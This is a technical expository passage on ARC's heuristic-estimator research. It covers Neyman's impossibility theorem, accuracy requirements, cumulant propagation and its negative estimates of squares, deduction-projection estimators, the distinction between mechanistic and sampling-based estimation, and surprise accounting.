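A natural repair is to take the centre of the region of possible solutions instead of an arbitrary point. If all we know about three circuits C₁, C₂ and C₃ is that their probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the centre gives 1/2 for each, as it should. If we then add a fourth circuit that outputs 1 exactly when all three do, its probability can't exceed any of the other three and is at least their sum minus 2. These facts hold for any three circuits, so they give no information about C₁. But the estimate for C₁ goes from 1/2 to 14/25, because higher values of p(C₁) leave more room for the fourth probability, so more of the region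 lies on that side. The repaired algorithm therefore fails the requirement about irrelevant arguments, a requirement that Neyman also found hard to state formally.

### Why some estimates must be impossible

Neyman's algorithm can output probability estimates below 0 or above 1. Neyman proved that any fast algorithm that satisfies both of his requirements will sometimes do the same, unless P = PP. If P = PP, a fast program could count the inputs that satisfy any formula, which few computer scientists think possible.

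The proof shows how to turn such an estimator into a counting program. The program takes a formula with k clauses of three variables each and treats the placement of the "not"s as additional inputs, which gives one large circuit that covers every formula of the same shape. It then gives the estimator a proof that this circuit outputs 1 on a fraction (7/8)^k of its inputs. Each clause can fail in eight ways, so the program also submits 8k short proofs, each showing that the circuit outputs 0 whenever a particular clause fails in a particular way.

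Because G respects proofs and linearity, its estimates for the individual inputs on which a given clause fails in a given way must average 0. None can be negative, so all are 0. On the remaining inputs, no estimate can exceed 1, but the overall average must be (7/8)^k, so each of these estimates must be exactly 1. G is therefore right about every input, and by linearity its estimate for any formula is the exact fraction of inputs that satisfy it. Multiplying this fraction by the number of inputs gives the number of satisfying inputs.

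An impossible estimate for one circuit is easy to correct, because anyone can submit a short proof that p(C) is at least 0. But nobody can submit an argument that corrects the estimates for all circuits at once. The theorem also depends on Neyman's version of linearity, which automatically links each circuit to its two halves. The 2022 version applies only to explicit sums, so someone would have to prove each link separately, and the theorem doesn't directly rule out a fast estimator that meets the original requirements.

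### Errors that an estimator cannot foresee

Linearity and respect for proofs evidently allow too many estimators, so in 2024 Christiano and colleagues looked for a further requirement that would exclude the unreasonable ones. They started from the principle that a rational person who expects new evidence to raise or lower their estimate should adjust it already. By analogy, G's estimate of its own error should be zero.

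They state this formally in two ways. The first, iterated estimation, requires that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever Π′ is part of Π. In the digit example, let Π′ contain only π₁₀₁ and let Π contain π₁₀₂ as well. The inner estimate G(Y | Π) is 90. The outer G has only π₁₀₁ as an argument, so its estimate of that inner estimate should be 90.5, the same as its current estimate of Y. The text of π₁₀₂ does appear inside the expression, but the outer G should make use only of the arguments it has received as arguments.

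Error orthogonality extends this to a second quantity X. It requires that

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π. The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is an estimate of X that uses no further arguments. If the two were correlated, adding some multiple of the estimate of X to the estimate of Y would improve it, and G should have made that improvement already.

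The condition on Π₂ matters. Let X be the digit for √101, and suppose Π and Π₁ are empty, so that the estimates of Y and X are 90 and 4.5. If the outer G is given π₁₀₁, it estimates Y at 90.5. The estimated error is then 0.5, and the product is 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25. The outer G has a proof that the inner estimates lacked, so this result isn't a defect in G.

Christiano and colleagues found two problems with these requirements. First, G might satisfy iterated estimation through a special case in its code. It could check whether the expression it is given has the form G(Y | Π), with Π′ contained in Π, and if so, output G(Y | Π′). The equation would then hold whether or not G combined arguments sensibly. It's unclear whether this trick is compatible with respect for proofs, because someone could submit a proof of the actual value of G(Y | Π). Second, even the simplest equation that follows from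 either requirement contains G's own code, so it does little to determine what G should output for an ordinary expression.

### Accuracy over a distribution

Their alternative avoids the nested G's by replacing the outer one with an average over many expressions. It uses a probability distribution over expressions Y and a quantity X that is easy to compute for each of them. An estimator f is X-accurate if E[(Y − f(Y))X] = 0. When X is the constant 1, this means that the errors average to zero. When X is f(Y), it means that multiplying all the estimates by the same constant would not reduce their average squared error.

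For example, suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3c₂ has an average error of zero, and its error, 2c₁, is uncorrelated with the estimate. But the estimator is not c₁-accurate, because E[2c₁ × c₁] = 2, and anyone who knows c₁ can predict the error.

This suggests a way to merge arguments. If two arguments give separate estimates X₁ and X₂, linear regression finds the combination of them with the smallest average squared error, and that combination is accurate with respect to both. The regression requires knowing how strongly X₁ and X₂ are correlated, and this requirement is a serious obstacle even in a simple case.

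The case is the expected product of n normal variables with mean 0 and known covariances. Isserlis proved in 1918 that this equals a sum over all ways of dividing the variables into pairs, where each term is the product of the covariances of its pairs. For four variables, the sum is s₁₂s₃₄ + s₁₃s₂₄ + s₁₄s₂₃, where s₁₂ is the covariance of the first two variables, and so on. For 20 variables, it has over 650 million terms, and no fast method is known for computing it in general.

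An argument in this setting is a recipe for adding up some of the terms, and a short recipe can cover a huge number of them. For example, splitting the variables into groups of four and allowing only pairs within a group covers 3^(n/4) terms with a single product of n/4 factors. If the covariances are independent standard normal draws, the correlation between two such partial sums depends on how many terms they share. Christiano and colleagues proved that counting the shared terms is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the inputs that satisfy a formula. Their proof translates a formula into two recipes. The terms of one represent settings of the formula's variables, and the terms of the other represent ways to satisfy its clauses, so the shared terms correspond to satisfying inputs.

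So a fast program almost certainly can't find the exact linear combination that accuracy requires. The theorem doesn't cover more complicated ways of merging two arguments, and it is only a conjecture that those fail too. In many cases, a program can approximate the combination by drawing random terms from one recipe, checking how many also belong to the other, and running the regression with the resulting estimate. The running time depends on how much the arguments overlap, and becomes exponential if two huge recipes differ in just one term. Christiano and colleagues left open whether some other method avoids this.

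### Two ways to merge the same estimates

Another problem is that accuracy can favour the wrong merge, as the permanent of a square matrix shows. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. The number of choices grows so quickly with the size of the matrix that exact computation soon becomes infeasible.

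The presumption of independence gives three quick estimates. The first treats the column chosen in one row as independent of the columns chosen in the others, which for a 2 × 2 matrix gives (a + b)(c + d)/2. The second exchanges rows and columns and gives (a + c)(b + d)/2. The third treats both the rows and the columns as independent and gives (a + b + c + d)²/8.

The matrix with rows (3, 3) and (1, 1) has permanent 6. The row estimate is 6, and the column and whole-matrix estimates are both 8.

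If the entries are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, regression merges the three estimates accurately. For 2 × 2 matrices the formula is row + column − whole + 1/2, which gives 6.5 here. But for the matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 0), it gives 0 + 0 − 12.5 + 0.5 = −12. The permanent of that matrix is 0, and a matrix without negative entries cannot have a negative permanent. One could patch the estimator to return a fixed number whenever no entry is negative, but that would discard all three estimates in those cases.

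A more natural merge for such matrices is row × column / whole. It multiplies the whole-matrix estimate by one correction for the rows and another for the columns. This correctly gives 6 for the first matrix and 0 for the second, and it can't be negative if the entries aren't. But it fails the accuracy conditions, because its errors don't average to zero over the distributions that Christiano and colleagues considered. Accuracy concerns additive errors and doesn't suit estimates that combine by multiplication.

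Their broader objection is that accuracy requires a distribution over expressions, and the choice of distribution seems arbitrary when the question is about a single expression. They concluded that accuracy does not adequately replace iterated estimation and error orthogonality. In October 2024 they had no formal version of the principle that satisfied them.

### Learning from a track record

Logical induction, an algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, already assigns a probability to every mathematical statement. As Christiano and colleagues describe it, the algorithm receives a proof of some mathematical fact each day and updates its probabilities for all other statements, such as "the trillionth digit of π is 7". It combines many prediction methods and gives more weight to those that have done well so far.

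A logical inductor therefore learns from results. Showing it the heuristic argument for the twin prime conjecture would not automatically change its probability for the conjecture. According to Christiano and colleagues, it would eventually learn to trust such arguments after seeing them predict well. G should instead respond to an argument's content the first time the argument appears. This matters for a computational judge because some arguments will be of a new kind, and the claims that most need a judge are often never settled by a proof.

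Mathematicians are in a similar position to the logical inductor. They trust the presumption of independence largely because it has so often worked, but they can't say precisely when it should. A neural network trained to predict which mathematical statements are true might eventually become a good heuristic estimator, but researchers would still have to work out what rule it had learned.

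## Cumulant propagation: an estimator that runs, and where it fails

One family of heuristic estimators exists as working code. Christiano and colleagues described it in an appendix to their 2022 paper and named it cumulant propagation. It estimates each gate in a circuit from the gates before it, and accepts arguments about which gates are related. The code released with ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) applies it to wide random multilayer perceptrons, but the original version for small circuits is easier to follow.

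### Gates that share an input

The crudest method assumes that the two inputs of every gate are independent. Each input bit of the circuit is 1 with probability 1/2. If a gate's inputs a and b have estimated probabilities p and q of being 1, then the estimate is pq for a AND b, 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) for a OR b, and p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) for a XOR b.

Christiano and colleagues show what goes wrong with a small circuit like this one, which has three input bits:

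- s = z₁ XOR z₃
- a = (z₁ OR z₂) AND s
- b = (z₂ OR z₃) AND s
- output = a XOR b

Each OR gets 3/4 and s gets 1/2, so a and b each get 3/8. The output gets 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. But the circuit outputs 1 only on (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the true probability is 2/8, or 25%.

Every estimate before the last gate is correct. The error comes from treating a and b as independent when both depend on s. They are both 1 on two of the eight inputs, or 16/64 of the time, whereas independence would give 9/64. The difference, 7/64, is their covariance, Cov(a, b) = E[ab] − E[a]E[b]. The XOR of two bits equals a + b − 2ab, so leaving out the covariance raises the estimate by 14/64, from the correct 16/64 to 30/64.

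So the natural improvement is to estimate covariances as well as probabilities, and to use arguments to identify which covariances matter. If one argument shows that a circuit's output is the AND of k fair bits with no apparent relation, the estimate should be about 2^(−k). If another argument then shows that two of those bits are almost always equal, the estimate should roughly double.

### Means and covariances

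AND and XOR can both be written with sums and products, so Christiano and colleagues moved to circuits that add and multiply real numbers. The inputs z₁, z₂, … are independent draws from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and the task is to estimate the circuit's expected output.

Mean propagation keeps one number per node, its estimated mean. A constant's mean is its own value, and an input's mean is 0. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, which is always exact. For a product, the method multiplies the means, which is the presumption of independence. This fails when a circuit multiplies an input z by itself, because the method gives 0 × 0 = 0 but the true mean of z² is 1.

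Covariance propagation also keeps the variance of every node and the covariance of every pair. When it reaches a new node w, it computes the following from its earlier estimates, where t is any earlier node:

| New node w | Mean of w | Cov(w, t) | Variance of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant c | c | 0 | 0 |
| input | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| u + v | E[u] + E[v] | Cov(u, t) + Cov(v, t) | Var(u) + Var(v) + 2Cov(u, v) |
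| uv | E[u]E[v] + Cov(u, v) | E[v]Cov(u, t) + E[u]Cov(v, t) | Var(u)Var(v) + Cov(u, v)² + E[v]²Var(u) + E[u]²Var(v) + 2E[u]E[v]Cov(u, v) |

These rules are exact if the earlier estimates are, except for the last two entries for a product. Cov(uv, t) depends on how all three of u, v and t vary together, but covariances only describe pairs, so the method assumes that all the nodes are jointly Gaussian. Among all distributions with given means and covariances, the Gaussian has the maximum entropy, which roughly means that it adds the least information. Christiano and colleagues add that if the nodes are not Gaussian, it isn't clear in which direction the estimate should move.

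Repeated squaring shows where covariance propagation improves on mean propagation and where it fails. Squaring an input z three times gives z², z⁴ and z⁸. Mean propagation estimates all three means as 0. Covariance propagation estimates them as 1, 3 and 25, while the true means are 1, 3 and 105. The last estimate is too low because the method treats z² as a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 2, but the real z² is never negative and is occasionally very large.

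### An argument as a list of pairs

A circuit with n gates has about n²/2 pairs of nodes, so covariance propagation takes time proportional to n². Often most of the covariances are small or irrelevant. In the sparse version, an argument π is a list of pairs, and the program computes the covariances for those pairs and sets all others to 0. If people submit several arguments, the program merges their lists, so order and repetition don't affect the estimate.

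Take the circuit that computes (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂). With no argument, the estimate is 0 × 1 = 0. The argument that corrects it has three entries, and each one feeds the next:

1. The variance of z₂ is 1.
2. So Cov(1 + z₂, z₂) is 1.
3. So Cov(1 + z₂, z₁ + z₂) is 1, and the product has mean 0 × 1 + 1 = 1.

The estimate is exact. If any entry is missing, it returns to 0. Each line of the argument depends on the ones before it, as in a proof, but the argument doesn't assert anything. It only lists what to compute, and the program computes the values. A submitter therefore can't supply false values, although the choice of what to list still affects the estimate.

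### Cumulants

Covariances miss some relationships altogether. Let X and Y be independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Z = XY. Any two of the three are independent, so every covariance is 0. XYZ always equals 1, but a program that tracks only means and covariances will estimate it as 0.

Cumulants measure what is left over in this way. The cumulant of a group of variables, written κ(X₁, …, Xₙ), is defined by the rule that

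E[X₁X₂…Xₙ] = the sum, over every way of dividing the variables into groups, of the product of the groups' cumulants.

With one variable this gives κ(X) = E[X]. With two it gives E[XY] = κ(X, Y) + κ(X)κ(Y), so κ(X, Y) is the covariance. With three there are five ways to form groups:

E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + κ(X, Y)κ(Z) + κ(X, Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y, Z)κ(X) + κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z).

In the example with Z = XY, every term but the first is 0, so κ(X, Y, Z) = 1. If the variables split into two sets that are independent of each other, their joint cumulant is 0. For Gaussian variables, all cumulants of three or more variables are 0, which is why Isserlis's formula contains only pairs.

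This suggests broadening the presumption of independence by setting every unknown cumulant to 0. For two variables, this gives E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], and for three it gives the Gaussian assumption of covariance propagation. Christiano and colleagues do not think this is the right default in general, but they consider it better than nothing and see no obvious improvement.

### The general algorithm

The argument π is now a list of groups of nodes, in which a node may appear more than once. The program sorts the groups so that it handles earlier nodes first. For each group it takes the latest node, w, and writes R for the remaining nodes:

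1. If w is a constant, the cumulant is that constant when R is empty, and 0 otherwise.
2. If w is an input, the cumulant is 1 when the group is w and w again, and 0 otherwise.
3. If w = u + v, the cumulant is κ(u, R) + κ(v, R).
4. If w = uv, the cumulant is κ(u, v, R) plus the sum of κ(u, S)κ(v, T) over every way of splitting R into two parts S and T, either of which may be empty.

Whenever a rule calls for a cumulant that isn't on the list, the program uses 0. The final estimate is the cumulant of the output node on its own, which is its mean. (The pseudocode in the 2022 paper has u in both factors of the last rule, evidently a misprint.)

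On the repeated squares, tracking every cumulant of up to four nodes raises the estimate of E[z⁸] from 25 to 57. Tracking cumulants of up to five nodes gives exactly 105.

Tracking every group of nodes quickly takes too much computation. A circuit with 1,000 nodes has about 500,000 groups of two, 167 million groups of three and 42 billion groups of four. With a list π, the running time is roughly proportional to the square of the list's length, provided the program skips terms equal to 0 in the last rule.

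A good list can therefore save a lot of computation. Consider a circuit that multiplies 20 inputs together and then multiplies the result by each input once more. Its output is z₁²z₂²…z₂₀², which has mean 1. Mean and covariance propagation both give 0, because the relevant cumulant involves 21 nodes at once, the 20 inputs and their product. The circuit has more than 10^15 groups of 21 nodes, but an argument with about 60 entries is enough for the program to compute that cumulant and get the correct answer.

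Christiano and colleagues report that covariance propagation often gave much more reasonable estimates than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, and that higher cumulants helped more. They published no measurements, so in 2022 the case for the method rested mostly on intuition. They also note that it is easy to build circuits on which covariance propagation does worse than making no estimate.

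### Negative estimates of squares

According to Christiano and colleagues, cumulant propagation meets all of their requirements for G except respect for proofs. It often violates that requirement by giving a negative estimate for the square of a real number.

Suppose that X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, that Cov(X, Y) and Cov(Y, Z) are both 0.9, and that nobody has listed the pair (X, Z). Expanding the square gives

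E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 2Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2Cov(X, Z).

With the missing covariance set to 0, the estimate is −1.2. The default causes this error, because X and Z are both so strongly correlated with Y that they must also be correlated with each other. The two known covariances force Cov(X, Z) to lie between 0.62 and 1.

Replacing a negative estimate with 0 once someone has proved that the quantity is a square would violate linearity, because the estimates for the six terms of the expansion still add up to −1.2. Raising the estimate of Cov(X, Z) to 0.6 would restore linearity here by making the whole expression 0, but (X − 1.8Y + Z)² would then get an estimate of −0.04, which would need correcting too. Replacing negative estimates with 0 also discards information, since −1.2 and −1,000 both become 0. And 0 is an implausible estimate for this square, because it would mean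 that X − 2Y + Z is always 0.

The maximum-entropy guess does much better:

Cov(X, Z) = Cov(X, Y)Cov(Y, Z)/Var(Y) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

It makes X and Z independent given Y, which is Tao's advanced heuristic again. The estimate of the square becomes 0.42, and the estimate of the square of any other polynomial in X, Y and Z is also at least 0.

The same repair works on longer chains. Take five variables with variance 1, where each neighbouring pair has covariance 0.9, and add them with alternating signs. Setting the other covariances to 0 gives this sum a variance of 5 − 7.2 = −2.2. The maximum-entropy guess for the covariance of variables k places apart is 0.9^k, which gives a variance of about 1.06. A program can compute this variance in time proportional to the length of the chain, and the same holds when the known pairs form a tree.

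Christiano and colleagues did not know whether this extends to arbitrary lists of pairs. One can track all the covariances instead, but that gives up the speed gained by using a list. In a network with two linear layers of m units each, finding the variance of every output takes about m³ multiplications by the ordinary method, while an argument that lists about m pairs reduces this to about m². Leaving out the other pairs sometimes loses little accuracy, for instance when covariances fade quickly with distance and the list covers the near neighbours. In other cases the listed terms add up to a negative number, and someone has to decide what to presume about the rest. Guessing 0 for the total assumes that the unlisted terms exactly cancel the listed ones. Christiano and colleagues write that if nothing better is possible, this "calls into question some of our optimistic intuitions" about such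 estimates.

### Higher cumulants have no such repair

Suppose that X has mean 0, variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100, and third and fifth cumulants of 0. Nobody has supplied the sixth cumulant, so the program sets it to 0. The partition formula then gives E[X⁴] = 100 + 3 = 103 and E[X⁶] = 15 × 100 + 15 = 1,515, so

E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000 − 200 × 103 + 1,515 = −9,085.

(The 2022 paper gives −8,485 because it uses 100 for E[X⁴].) The default is again impossible, because the known values imply that E[X⁶] is at least 103², or 10,609, which requires a sixth cumulant of at least 9,094.

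Maximum entropy doesn't help, because no distribution with these values has the most entropy. Suppose a variable is almost always a standard Gaussian draw but takes the value 100 or −100 once in a million times. The rare values barely change the variance, but they add 100 to the fourth moment, as required, and a million to the sixth. If the rare value is instead 1,000 in size and appears once in ten billion times, the distribution is even closer to a Gaussian, and the fourth moment gains the same 100, but the sixth gains 100 million. Continuing this way brings the entropy as close as we like to that of a Gaussian, but the sixth cumulant grows without limit, so we don't get a usable default for it.

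Suppose we know the joint distribution of every set of five out of six variables, but not the joint cumulant of all six. Maximum entropy then gives a best guess for E[X₁X₂…X₆], but Christiano and colleagues knew of no algorithm that even approximates it in reasonable time.

The permanent raises the same difficulty without any missing cumulants. If a matrix's entries are the inner products of a list of vectors, a short proof shows that its permanent is a sum of squares and so can't be negative. An argument might list some of the products that make up the permanent and presume the rest are 0. For three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another, the matrix has 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 elsewhere, and its permanent is 1.5. An argument that lists only the two products with no diagonal entry gives an estimate of −1/4, which the proof rules out. Each product corresponds to a permutation, and a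 better estimator is known when the listed permutations commute, as they do here, but not for lists in general.

These failures matter for a judge because proofs about squares are simple and common. A one-line proof shows that (X − 2Y + Z)² is not negative, and an estimator that contradicts that proof is worse than a proof checker on that question. Christiano and colleagues believe this problem is closely connected to another failure of cumulant propagation, which assigns probabilities below 0 or above 1 to the outputs of Boolean circuits. Neyman's theorem about such impossible probabilities does not rule out an estimator that corrects its estimate for each square when someone submits the proof.

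### Deduction and projection

Covariance propagation belongs to a wider class of methods called deduction-projection estimators, which Wu (2025) describes in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, a Harvard bachelor's thesis based mostly on work at ARC. These estimators alternate between deduction steps, which carry out part of the calculation exactly, and projection steps, which replace the result with the closest member of a simpler family because it may be very complicated. Without the projections, the final answer would be exact, but the calculation would usually be far too long.

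For a neural network, covariance propagation starts with Gaussian inputs and passes them through one layer. The result is generally no longer Gaussian, so the estimator replaces it with the Gaussian that has the same means and covariances, which is the closest one by a standard measure, and continues to the next layer. Weighted sums are easy to handle exactly. If a Gaussian quantity has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its mean after a ReLU is

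μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a value below a given point.

In the earlier two-unit network, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with standard normal inputs, each difference has mean 0 and variance 2. Each ReLU therefore has mean 1.414 × 0.399, or about 0.564, and the output has mean 1.128. This estimate is exact because no step so far has required a projection. The formula also works for rare events. ReLU(x − 10) is non-zero with probability below 10^(−23), so random samples would almost certainly all be 0, but the formula gives its mean directly.

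Covariances after a ReLU are harder to compute because they involve a two-variable probability with no simple formula. A program can approximate that probability numerically, or it can apply the ReLU to one unit at a time and project back to a Gaussian after each. Wu prefers the numerical approach because every extra projection makes the Gaussian approximation worse.

Projecting onto actual distributions prevents some of the failures above. The average of a square is non-negative under any distribution, so as long as the program's current state is an actual distribution, every square it computes from that state has a non-negative estimate. Cumulant propagation beyond covariances lacks this guarantee. Constants and Gaussians are the only distributions whose cumulants are all 0 beyond some order, so a list with a non-zero third or fourth cumulant and only zeros beyond the fourth describes no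 distribution. Wu notes that the higher versions have no neat interpretation as projection onto a set of distributions.

Covariance propagation can still fail to respect proofs. It replaces z² with a Gaussian of mean 1 and variance 2, which is negative about 24% of the time, so it estimates the mean of ReLU(−z²) at about 0.20. A one-line proof shows that ReLU(−z²) is always 0.

The framework also changes the role of arguments. Wu considers two interpretations. In one, the arguments have disappeared because the designer has built the relevant insight into an estimator for one type of problem. In the other, the choice of the simpler family is itself the argument. In both, someone has already done part of what G was supposed to let other parties do by submitting arguments, so a debater could hardly use such an estimator to make a new kind of point.

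### Repairs since 2024

Wu suggests replacing the single Gaussian with a richer family, such as a mixture of Gaussians. The thesis tries this on a small recurrent network (one that reads its input one item at a time) trained on a toy task. The network's accuracy changes only in jumps as its weights change, so ordinary training can't improve it directly and uses a smoother substitute. Training on deductive estimates of the accuracy often worked better than training on the standard substitute. This is evidence that the estimates are useful in a very small setting, but not evidence about whether they respect proofs.

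ARC still uses the general scheme of deduction and projection. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) applies it to several other problems and describes the new cumulant propagation algorithm for wide random networks in the same terms. But ARC's current goal is accuracy compared with random sampling, and by that standard a negative estimate of a square is just another error, possibly a small one. Better accuracy on random networks would not by itself give G a way to combine arbitrary arguments without contradicting a proof.

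People outside ARC are also working on the method. Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, proposes a calibrated version for networks with 32 layers. The paper is an AI-assisted entry to a public challenge run by ARC and has not been peer reviewed. It addresses stability in deep networks but not respect for proofs.

ARC also does not expect cumulant propagation to work on the two-layer networks in *Competing with sampling*, where the second layer's weights may be trained or chosen in the worst possible way. The method drops high-order cumulants on the assumption that they are small. That can be a good approximation in a wide network with random weights, but chosen weights can make the high-order cumulants the largest.

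## Explaining a fact versus observing it

Cumulant propagation and similar methods estimate a function's average output without running the function on any example. The restriction is strange, since running the function is usually easier and gives strong evidence. ARC's reasons for it depend on the difference between observing that something is true and explaining why.

### A hundred checked inputs

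Suppose a function M takes n bits and returns 0 or 1. A crude heuristic argument gives an average output of 0 and provides no other information about M's structure. Someone then runs M on 100 inputs, and it returns 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. ARC thinks the heuristic estimator G should return 100/2ⁿ, which counts the 100 observed ones and keeps the default of 0 for every other input. For n = 20, that is about 0.0001. Wu describes the same case with a default of 1/2, which gives about 0.50005.

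The sampler's answer is much better if the 100 inputs were random, because a function that returned 1 on fewer than 95% of its inputs would produce 100 ones in a row less than 0.6% of the time. An ideal reasoner would use this evidence, but G is designed to ignore it. ARC believes that if M always returns 1, there is a short explanation of why, but G should not output 1 until someone supplies it.

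Wu calls the sampler's reasoning inductive, because it generalizes from a few observed cases to a larger class. Deductive reasoning starts from the structure of the expression. Both kinds of argument support Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The inductive argument is that computers have verified every case up to 4 × 10¹⁸. The deductive argument is that primes are common enough to give a large even number many chances to be such a sum.

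Wu acknowledges that inductive arguments are often more convincing than deductive ones, and a deductive estimate can be terrible. One of Wu's examples is the number of valid Sudoku grids. There are 9⁸¹ ways to fill a grid with digits, and 27 rows, columns and boxes must each contain all nine digits. Treating these 27 conditions as independent gives an estimate of about 0.00003 valid grids. Counting the ways to satisfy the nine boxes exactly, and presuming independence only for the rows and columns, gives about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

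Deductive estimates are still worth having mainly because some events are too rare to measure by sampling. Suppose a program flags an AI system's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the system shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is about 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but ARC notes that about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, which can then be multiplied. ARC also hopes to use explanations to notice when a system produces a familiar result for an unfamiliar reason, as when a camera shows a smiling face because someone has tampered with it.

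A computational judge that generalized from submitted examples would be easy to fool, because a debater could search for 100 inputs on which M returns 1 and submit only those. The judge could avoid this by drawing its own samples.

### Why banning randomness is not enough

A program that always checks the first 100 inputs and generalizes from them is clearly inductive, even though it uses no randomness. So the absence of randomness is not enough to define a deductive estimator.

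Wu gives a stronger counterexample. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, called a seed, into a much longer string that no fast program can distinguish from a random one. Computer scientists widely believe that some generators have seeds short enough for a program to try them all. The program could run a sampler once for each seed and average the results. The answer would be the same every time and about as accurate as real sampling, but it would still depend on the assumption that the inputs checked are typical.

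Banning all evaluation of M would be too strict. Suppose M takes 100 bits but only the first 10 affect its output, and M happens to return 1 on 49% of the 1,024 possible settings of those 10 bits. An argument can show that the other 90 bits don't matter, but there may be no further reason for the 49%. In this case ARC wants G to run M on all 1,024 settings. Given the argument, these settings cover every input, so G doesn't have to generalize.

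Wu is even willing to use random draws inside a deductive estimate to approximate the two-variable probabilities in covariance propagation, because a two-dimensional problem is small enough to explore thoroughly. Others could reasonably set a different limit on such sampling.

### Obfuscated code

Obfuscation separates observing from explaining more sharply. An obfuscator rewrites a circuit into one that computes the same function but is very hard to understand. In the strongest form that cryptographers believe possible, if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no fast program can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

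For example, a circuit might always output 1 because its last step takes the OR of a value and its negation. After obfuscation, anyone can still run the circuit on random inputs and see that it returns 1 each time. But the reason is no longer visible in the code, and a fast program that looks for it will probably fail.

The obfuscated circuit may still have an explanation, since whoever obfuscated it could provide the original circuit and a record of every change. Wu treats obfuscation as an obstacle to finding explanations, and hopes to avoid it for neural networks by building the explanation during training, while the structure is still forming.

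Some proofs can be obfuscated too. Wu cites a method that rewrites a proof so that a fast program can't tell which of two equally long proofs of the same theorem the rewritten one came from. A proof checker for the right proof system would accept the rewritten proof, but Wu thinks it should not count as deductive, so an argument can be logically valid without being deductive in this sense.

### What follows from the missing definition

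ARC says it has no formal definition of "mechanistic", its current word for deductive estimates. As a rule of thumb, it asks whether a method avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, though it describes this test as not entirely correct.

The lack of a definition of "mechanistic" hardly matters for a particular algorithm, because anyone can measure its accuracy and speed. It matters much more for ARC's general conjecture that mechanistic estimates can match the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of compute. Without the word "mechanistic", ordinary sampling would satisfy the conjecture trivially. The conjecture therefore can't be proved or refuted as it stands, although ARC can prove special cases using algorithms that everyone agrees are mechanistic. *Low probability estimation*, a talk summary published by the research organization FAR.AI, suggests that the conjecture might offer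 a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but that definition would be circular as long as the conjecture contains the undefined word.

A judge program can't enforce a rule that nobody has defined, but it could restrict the form of arguments. Cumulant propagation does this by accepting only lists of groups of nodes. Such a list can't express "these 100 inputs are typical", but it also can't express many good arguments.

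### Counting surprise in bits

Even among valid deductive arguments, some explain much more than others. If someone runs a circuit on every possible input and gets 1 each time, they have proved that it always outputs 1, but they may still have no idea why. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a post from 2024, proposes a way to score the difference:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the fact given the explanation.

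An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one fair coin landing heads has 1 bit and ten fair coins all landing heads have 10. The first term counts how often something in the explanation "just worked out" for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the fact still is given the explanation, and a lower total is better.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight input bits. The top and bottom halves each combine all eight bits in a tree of AND and OR gates with some NOTs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs 1 on all 256 possible inputs.

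| What the explanation points out | Explanation (bits) | Fact given explanation (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| the last gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which gives 256 bits. Checking them all moves those 256 bits from the second term to the first, so an exhaustive check scores no better than no explanation.

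Specifying that the last gate is OR rather than AND takes 1 bit. An OR of two random bits is 1 three quarters of the time, so the surprise of each output falls to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

The next explanation compares the two halves of the circuit. Each input bit enters one half through a NOT and the other half without one. At the later layers, the NOTs in the two halves match. Specifying this adds 15 bits, one for each matching or opposite pair. As a result, corresponding wires in the two halves tend to disagree. Their correlation starts at −1 and, averaged over random choices of gates, shrinks by half at each layer, reaching −1/8 at the final OR. This raises the probability of a 1 from 75% to 78.125%. The explanation saves only slightly more than the 15 bits it adds.

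But it makes the last step possible. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so noticing this saves another 7 bits. Together, this pattern and the pattern of NOTs make the bottom half the exact negation of the top half, so one of the two is always true. The total falls to 23 bits. A search that required a large improvement at every step would have missed this explanation.

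ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then copying and negating it, so it has good reason to think there is nothing more to find. More generally, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the number of bits of optimization that went into producing the fact. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Under this method, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that memorizes facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

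ARC counted the bits by hand, with 1 bit for the final OR and none for the fact that both halves have the same tree shape, which it treated as given. A program would need a precise rule for such choices.

### Grading explanations with proofs

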